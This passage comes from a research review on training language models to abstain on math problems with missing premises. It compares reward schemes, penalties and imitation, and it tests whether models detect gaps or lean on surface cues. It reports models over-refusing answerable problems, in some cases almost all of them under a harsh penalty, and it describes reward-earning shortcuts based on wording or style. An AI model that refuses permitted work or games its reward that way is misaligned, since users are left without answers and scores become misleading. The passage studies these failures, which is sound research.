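| Llama 3.1 8B | Answerable problems only | 6.2 | 84.2% | 43.2% | 3.3% |
| | "I don't know" | 51.3 | 83.3% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
| | Questions and formulas | 53.6 | 81.4% | 41.6% | 4.2% |

Both methods produced large gains over ordinary training, but the difference between them is small for two of the three models. Most scores for both methods are also close to 50, the score a program would get by always abstaining. The accuracy figures show that the models don't always abstain, but they don't show how well each model responds to a missing premise.

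The training curves show that abstentions became common early, and that questions and formulas then gradually replaced some of them. The rewards make this order likely, because switching from an invented answer to an abstention gains 1.3 points, while switching from an abstention to a question gains only another 0.7 and requires the model to work out what to ask.

Both Qwen3 models lost less accuracy with the new method than with rewarding "I don't know", but they still scored 2 to 4 points lower on GSM8K than after ordinary training. Llama lost less accuracy with the new method on MATH500 but more on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B averaged 59.0 on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, after either ordinary training or the new method. On SciBench, a set of college science problems, it scored 56.0 after ordinary training and 53.7 after the new method.

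The source of the unanswerable problems mattered more than these differences between rewards. With the same amount of training data, models scored 51.7 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark when trained on Tong and colleagues' variants, 47.4 when trained on SUM's and 15.4 when trained on problems made in the style of TreeCut. The models trained on TreeCut-style problems kept the highest accuracy on GSM8K (94.0%), perhaps because they had learned little about abstaining on ordinary word problems. Tong and colleagues' variants had an advantage in this comparison because the same editing process had produced the benchmark.

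Using the same categories for training and testing can also inflate test scores. If the classifier misclassifies a stock phrase as a useful question, a model can learn the phrase during training and then get credit for it on the test. Tong and colleagues recommend checking the results with an independent scoring method and more human judges.

### Learning from good responses

A model can also learn to abstain by imitation alone. Xue and colleagues tried this because changing the prompt had little effect on small models.

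Xue and colleagues produced additional unsolvable problems for training with the same method as for ReliableMath. They then used rejection sampling, generating several responses to each problem and keeping only those that solved it, identified it as unsolvable or otherwise counted as reliable. They trained small models to imitate these responses and report that this significantly improved the models' reliability on math.

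Imitation has an advantage for small models because they learn from complete examples and don't first have to produce a good abstention by chance. But it can also encourage over-refusal. Liang and colleagues tested replacing reinforcement learning entirely with imitation, using example responses that DeepSeek-V3 wrote to the problems from the reinforcement stage. The resulting model abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions and identified the missing information in 63.6%, both higher than Abstain-R1. But it also abstained on 24.1% of the answerable questions and solved only 47.1%, 10 points fewer than Abstain-R1.

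### Penalties for wrong answers

Another way to discourage guessing is to deduct points for wrong answers, without adding any unanswerable problems. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average when it answers, so answering pays only if

λ < p/(1 − p).

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this threshold on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it gave an answer, so the threshold was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps with four penalties and then tested it on 500 other problems.

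| Penalty for a wrong answer | Compared with the threshold | Problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | One quarter | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | About 6% |
| 9.38 | Four times | 99% or more in both runs |

The model had abstained on 2% of the problems before training, so penalties below the threshold hardly changed its behaviour. When the penalty was four times the threshold, it abstained on almost every problem, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. All the problems had answers, so each of these abstentions was an over-refusal.

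The model still answered 94% of the problems at 1.25 times the threshold because p rose during training, so the result is consistent with the formula. With that penalty, answering is the better choice once the model is right about 75% of the time, and its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed that level within 40 steps. At four times the threshold, it would have needed to be right 90% of the time, but its accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering.

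Ideally, a model would apply the threshold to each problem separately, answering those it can solve reliably and abstaining on the rest. The model showed some sign of this at 1.25 times the threshold, where it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others. But with the harshest penalty, it also abstained on problems it could solve reliably.

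The training algorithm probably explains this. The model responds to each problem eight times, and the algorithm reinforces the responses that score above the average for that problem. If all eight are correct, none is above average, and the problem has no effect on training. Meanwhile, training on hard problems makes "I don't know" more likely, and that change in the model's weights can carry over to easy problems. Bottman and Oblomkov measured such carry-over in a separate task, judging whether a statement follows from a set of rules, and found that an update on one problem moved the verdict on nearly all problems by a similar amount.

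A lenient start may reduce the risk. In one run with the mildest penalty, the model's accuracy when it answered rose from 71% to 79% by step 40. At that accuracy the threshold is 3.8, so a penalty of 2.93 would no longer exceed it. On the task with logical rules, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a collapse occurred when they used low rewards for attempts from the start, but not when they started with generous rewards and reduced them to that level. They did not try this schedule on GSM8K.

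Penalties for wrong answers also don't distinguish a missing premise from a difficult problem. If a training set contained both, and any definite answer to an unanswerable problem counted as wrong, whether the model should answer would depend only on its chance of being marked right. That chance is zero for James's weekly distance when the sprint length is missing, and close to zero for an olympiad problem far beyond the model's ability. The model would learn to write "I don't know" in both cases, and would get no reward for recognizing that only the first problem is missing information.

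## Are models detecting the gap or recognising a surface pattern?

A model may abstain on an unanswerable variant because it has worked out that the stated facts allow more than one answer, or because it has reacted to a surface cue, a feature of the wording that lets it predict unanswerability without reasoning about the mathematics. The reply and the score are the same either way, but a model that relies on cues will probably fail when a user forgets a number and the text still reads normally.

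One response printed by Shi and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has detected the gap or recognised a surface pattern. The blackboard variant omits the fact that the consecutive numbers start at 1. A model trained on SUM called the first number a and the count n, wrote an equation for the erased number, and replied "I don't know" because infinitely many combinations of a and n would fit.

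In fact, only four do. The model's verdict is right, but its argument leaves out the requirement that all the numbers be whole. By the same argument, it would have to reject the original problem, where the count and the erased number are also two unknowns in one equation. The answer there is 7 only because both must be whole numbers. Shi and colleagues omit some of the model's reasoning, so it may have considered more than they print.

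### Cues that editing leaves behind

Each way of making a variant leaves its own cues. In this table, the middle column describes benchmark variants, and the last column gives invented problems that share the cue but have an answer.

| Cue | Unanswerable variant | Answerable problem with the same cue |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in place of a number | Jack gets some emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening. How many more did he get later in the day than in the morning? | The same emails, but the question is how many more he got in the evening than in the afternoon (3) |
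| A range | Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones. How many does she have in all? | Nadine has more than 20 pebbles but fewer than 22. How many does she have? (21) |
| Fewer numbers | James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week. How far does he run? | How many days are there in 6 weeks? (42) |
| An object not mentioned before | A story about cookies, then "How many pencils does she have?" | Paco has 3 ordinary dogs. How many legs do they have? (12) |
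| No question | Five consecutive positive integers starting with a have average b. | Jack has 5 pens and buys 3 more. Find his total. (8) |
| Broken grammar | Janet's ducks "lay eggs per day" | Janet ducks lays 16 egg a day and she eat 3. How many is left? (13) |
| Very short text | How many bolts in total does it take? | What is 15% of 80? (12) |

Some edits leave a problem reading as naturally as before. In SUM's polynomial problem, o3-mini swapped the ends of two lists of values, so that a list beginning P(1) = P(4) now runs up to P(3n − 1). The last term doesn't belong, because 1, 4, 7 and so on leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, while 3n − 1 leaves a remainder of 2. A solver has to check the pattern to notice the error.

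Rewriting can also change a problem's overall style, which gives a model another cue. For their training data, Tong and colleagues had a language model rewrite every edited problem as fluent text, but they took the answerable problems directly from the DeepScaleR collection. In one example from their benchmark, the original puzzle about Jayant's relative has 16 words, while the variant has 40 and adds a family gathering and a curious cousin. A model could therefore earn rewards by abstaining whenever a problem sounds as if a language model wrote it. This habit would also work on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, because the same process produced its variants.

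Training can favour a cue even if it is unreliable. Suppose "some" appears in 20% of the variants and 5% of the originals, and variants make up a tenth of the training problems. A problem that contains "some" is then unanswerable with probability

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 31%,

compared with about 9% for a problem without it. Under SUM's reward rule, a model that knew only this would gain by refusing a problem with "some" whenever its chance of solving it was below 44%. For other problems, the threshold would be about 9%. The model would do best by becoming suspicious of "some", although most problems with that word would still have an answer.

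Programs have exploited cues like these in language inference, the task of determining whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the second sentence. It was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Crowdworkers had been asked to write second sentences with a given relationship to the first, and for contradictions they often used a negative word such as "nobody". The SQuAD 2.0 team found that unanswerable questions generated by a program were much easier to spot than handwritten ones, which suggests a similar problem in reading comprehension.

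### Visible flaws and hidden ones

If models rely on cues, they should abstain more often when a flaw is easy to see, and they do, though not consistently. Besides the sets with swapped questions and deleted numbers, Fan and colleagues made a third set, MiP-Formula, from 50 computer-generated formulas with undefined variables. In one item, the model must find the value of ln(a + b) without being given a or b. They rated these flaws as easy to spot as those in the swapped questions. The table shows how often models abstained, with the two reasoning models at the bottom.

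| Model | Swapped question | Undefined variables | One number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.0% | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | 98.7% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 98.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 70.0% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 85.7% | 53.8% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 6.0% | 16.5% |

The five non-reasoning models abstained on 92% to 99% of the swapped questions but on only 44% to 55% of the problems with one deleted number. Gemini 1.5 almost always abstained when the question asked about the wrong object, but it did so on only 10 of the 50 formulas. It may have treated the letters as ordinary algebra and returned an expression, which would not count as abstaining unless it also pointed out the missing values. Whatever the reason, a model can evidently detect that a question doesn't match its story without generally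 checking whether the facts determine an answer.

Even the middling scores on problems with deleted numbers could come from a surface cue. The originals had two or three numerical conditions. Suppose each condition appears as one number, and a program abstains whenever a problem contains fewer than two numbers. It would abstain on every variant of a two-number problem. If half of the originals had two numbers, it would abstain on 50% of the variants and none of the originals, which is close to what the non-reasoning models did. There is no sign that the models follow this rule, but a program could get such scores without doing any mathematics.

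Scores for each kind of edit should help answer this question, but those Tong and colleagues report for the Missing-Premise Benchmark are hard to trust. Models score around 12 when an edit makes a relationship vague, around 5 when it removes a number, and less than 1 when it makes a qualifier irrelevant or narrows a condition. Taken at face value, these scores mean that models handle removed numbers better than altered qualifiers.

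However, the scores barely differ between models. GPT-5 scores 5.06 for removed numbers and Llama 3.3 70B scores 5.47, although their overall scores are 20.07 and 4.11. If the six kinds of edit cover the whole benchmark, an overall average must lie between the lowest and highest averages for the separate kinds. GPT-5's highest score for any one kind is 11.50, far below its overall score. The scores for the separate kinds therefore can't be ordinary averages, so they are weak evidence about which edits are easier.

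The difficulty ratings in ReliableMath are more useful. Xue and colleagues found that, with the prompt that allowed "unsolvable" as an answer, every model did better on flaws experts had rated obvious than on those that took reasoning to find. Models also generally did better on contradictions, where a reader can compare the two conflicting facts on the page, than on removed conditions, which leave no text to examine.

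Xue and colleagues also compared results by the source of the original problems. The table shows how often two models solved the originals and how often their reasoning identified the flaw in the variants, again with "unsolvable" allowed as an answer.

| Source | DeepSeek-R1: solved | DeepSeek-R1: found flaw | GPT-4o: solved | GPT-4o: found flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 70.0% | 69.7% | 10.0% | 21.2% |
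| AMC | 90.4% | 70.5% | 44.6% | 29.5% |
| MATH | 93.0% | 71.4% | 70.0% | 29.6% |
| MinervaMath | 41.0% | 70.9% | 34.0% | 25.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 found the flaw in about 70% of the variants, both on sets where it could solve 93% of the originals and on sets where it could solve only 41%. GPT-4o solved three of the 30 AIME problems but found the flaw in about a fifth of their variants. Xue and colleagues conclude that recognising an unsolvable problem does not depend on how hard the original was. A model that could find gaps only by working towards an answer should find fewer of them in harder problems such as AIME's, so these results suggest that the models usually find the flaw by reading the problem, before they get far into a solution.

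A model can find a flaw by reading the problem without relying on a surface pattern. For example, it's possible to see that x can't be 0 in log x without solving the problem. GPT-5 gave credit only when the reasoning identified the flaw. DeepSeek-R1's rate may have stayed steady partly because it wrote the variants.

Actual reasoning would produce most of these patterns too. A careful person would notice a question about pencils in a story about cookies sooner than a missing sprint length, and would take longer to find a flaw that experts rated hard. Better results on visible flaws therefore don't show whether a model is reasoning or relying on surface cues. Answerable problems that look odd, such as those in the last column of the table of cues, would help distinguish the two. A model that checks the facts should solve them, while one that relies on the cues should refuse some of them.

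### Transfer to factual questions

Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface patterns, because training on math problems edited to be unanswerable also changed how the models responded to factual questions. They tested this on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions such as "where are all aliens located?" When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99%, up from 9%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 70%, up from 1%.

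This does rule out the narrowest shortcut, in which a model learns only to react to missing numbers, because a question about aliens contains no trace of an edited math problem. But the test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

A model can score well on answerable math problems even if it only recognises a surface pattern. A model that attempted anything resembling an ordinary math problem and said "I don't know" to everything else would get a perfect score on SelfAware and lose no points on GSM8K. The five answerable test sets that Shi and colleagues used all cover math and science, so none of them would expose such a model.

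SelfAware is also a poor measure of whether a model detects missing premises. Liang and colleagues found that, before any special training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 82.3% of SelfAware's questions but only 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, many of which lack a necessary fact. It seems the model tended to refuse speculative questions but was not very good at detecting missing information.

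In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a mixture that included SUM variants, answerable math problems and trivia questions. On short questions, a wrong answer earned nothing and a refusal earned 0.1 points. They tested the models on SelfAware and on two sets of answerable factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

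The table shows the share of questions refused by the version of each model whose reward ignored the written reasoning. For SimpleQA and TriviaQA, the figures are the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers, so they may include a few malformed replies.

| Model | SelfAware (no answer) | SimpleQA (has answer) | TriviaQA (has answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 53.9% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
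| Qwen3-4B after training | 93.4% | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| MiMo-7B before training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| MiMo-7B after training | 92.6% | 85.7% | 29.8% |

After training, Qwen3-4B refused the answerable SimpleQA questions as often as the unanswerable SelfAware ones. This was sensible, because it had answered only 2.7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly before training. But those questions do have answers, so the model can't have been detecting a missing answer when it refused them. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to refuse unless it was fairly confident, and this alone could produce a high score on SelfAware.

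The order in which the models learned supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues report that MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly rose until later. Refusing more often was apparently much easier to learn than answering better. But the training data included TriviaQA questions, so this part of the experiment doesn't test transfer to an unfamiliar subject.

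Xue and colleagues ran a cleaner transfer test that also included answerable questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on math, then gave it factual questions from the KUQ dataset, some with known answers and some without. After the imitation stage, the model said "I don't know" to 10.9% of the answerable questions and 12.5% of the unanswerable ones. DeepSeek-R1, which didn't have this training but had a prompt that allowed the reply, said it to 8.2% of the answerable questions and 57.9% of the unanswerable ones.

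By this measure, the small model barely distinguished the two kinds of question. But Xue and colleagues also wanted it to say "I don't know" when a question was too hard for it, and it could answer very few of the known questions. The verdict that a question has no answer is more relevant. After training, the model gave this verdict for 25.2% of the unknown questions, up from 17.8% with the standard prompt before training. The results for the known questions don't separate this verdict from ordinary wrong answers, so the model may also have given it more often to questions that do have answers.

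Abstain-R1's results are more encouraging. Liang and colleagues tested the model on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice set that wasn't part of its training. Training raised its refusal rate from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions but only from 15.3% to 16.8% on answerable ones, so the difference between the two rates grew from 14.7 to 23.3 points. A uniform increase in refusals would have left that difference unchanged, which suggests that training made the model somewhat more selective, although it still failed to refuse about 60% of the unanswerable questions.

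Shi and colleagues' math results are better evidence for detection than the SelfAware results. The SUM-trained Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable UMWP problems and still solved 88% of GSM8K, so it refused at most 12% of GSM8K. Because most of UMWP's original problems come from GSM8K, the two sets share subjects and style. Human annotators made the edits in UMWP, whereas o3-mini wrote the training variants, so a model that had learned only o3-mini's style would not have done so well.

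However, Shi and colleagues adapted SUM's five kinds of edit from UMWP. Both datasets therefore contain vague words, ranges and questions about unrelated objects, and a model could have learned these cues from one and used them on the other.

### Depending on the instruction

The "I don't know" instruction in SUM's prompts can't reveal which problems are unanswerable, because it appears with the answerable ones too. But a model might learn to abstain only when the instruction is present, and few users would think to include it.

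Results from Tong and colleagues suggest that the instruction can matter a lot. They added it when they scored only whether models abstained, but they don't describe adding it for the five-category scale. With the instruction, the Qwen3-8B model trained only on answerable problems abstained on 52.1% of SUM's unanswerable problems. On the five-category scale, the same model scored 9.41. Abstentions, formulas and questions each earn at least 50 points on that scale, so together they could have made up at most 19% of its responses.

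The model trained to say "I don't know" seems to have depended much less on the instruction. With the instruction, it abstained on 91.2% of the same problems. Without it, the model scored 42.95 on the five-category scale, which implies that it abstained on about 86% if nearly all its responses were either plain abstentions or unacknowledged inventions.

These comparisons are rough because the two tests differ in both scoring and prompts. They also cover only unanswerable problems, so they don't show whether the instruction also made the first model refuse answerable ones. A proper test would run the same model on the same pairs with and without the instruction, and use the same judge to score all the responses.

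### Controls that could separate the explanations

A simple way to look for surface cues is to train a classifier to predict whether a problem is unanswerable from how often each word and number appears in it, ignoring their order. This classifier can't follow the mathematics, so if its AUC on new problems is well above 0.5, the labels can be partly predicted from the wording alone.

This works best on complete pairs of an original problem and its variant. Words such as "sprint" or "pencil" appear about equally often in both, so only the words that the edit changed can help the classifier. Each pair must also be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so that the classifier can't use what it learned from one member to judge the other.

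A high score would show that a shortcut exists, but a language model might still solve the same problems without using it. A low score would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out cues that depend on word order, such as the missing number in "lay eggs per day".

Scoring by pair catches a model that refuses everything but, as the example of counting numbers shows, not one that reacts to the edit. Better controls keep the cue and change whether the missing number is needed to answer the question. The SVAMP problem in which Jack gives Dorothy 31 pencils is well suited to this, because either person's starting number can be replaced by "some".

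| Starting pencils | How many does Jack have now? | How many does Dorothy have now? |
|---|---|---|
| Jack has 142 and Dorothy has 50 | 111 | 81 |
| Jack has 142 and Dorothy has some | 111 | Unanswerable |
| Jack has some and Dorothy has 50 | Unanswerable | 81 |

Only one of the two questions about each edited story can be answered. A model that abstains whenever it sees "some" would therefore be wrong on two of the four edited problems. A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word would also do no better than chance on these four. To get them all right, a model has to connect the question to the number it depends on. With many such sets of problems, researchers could measure how much a model's abstentions depend on that connection.

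Variants that a language model has rewritten need a different control. The same model could rewrite the originals in the same style without removing any information. If a tested model refused these rewritten originals more often than the untouched ones, it would be reacting to the style. Researchers could also include such rewrites among the answerable training problems, so that style no longer predicted the reward.

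Researchers could also test models on kinds of edit that they haven't seen in training, for example by using vague wording only in the test. Tong and colleagues' comparison of training data comes close to this. Training on TreeCut-style problems helped only a little on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, although a model that had learned to check in general whether the facts determine an answer should have done much better. The TreeCut-trained models may have learned a shortcut, or a real skill that works only on chains of prices.

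Asking a model to name the missing fact is a more direct test, since a guess will rarely be right. On Abstain-Test, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right reason in 89.1% of its refusals, and the trained 3-billion-parameter model Abstain-R1 did so in 80.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 47.2% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason in only 4.9% of those refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 33.8% and never gave the right reason.

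Low rates like these don't prove that a model was guessing. When Liang and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused about as often as before (45.9%), but it gave the right reason in 80% of its refusals. The examples may have shown the model what sort of explanation to give. They may also have prompted it to look for a gap it had missed.

A stricter test would ask the model for two situations that fit all the stated facts but give different answers. A program could check many of these replies by substituting the values into the problem's equations, without having to judge an explanation. On the blackboard problem, the SUM-trained model would have had to find two of the four combinations that exist, rather than just assert that there were infinitely many.
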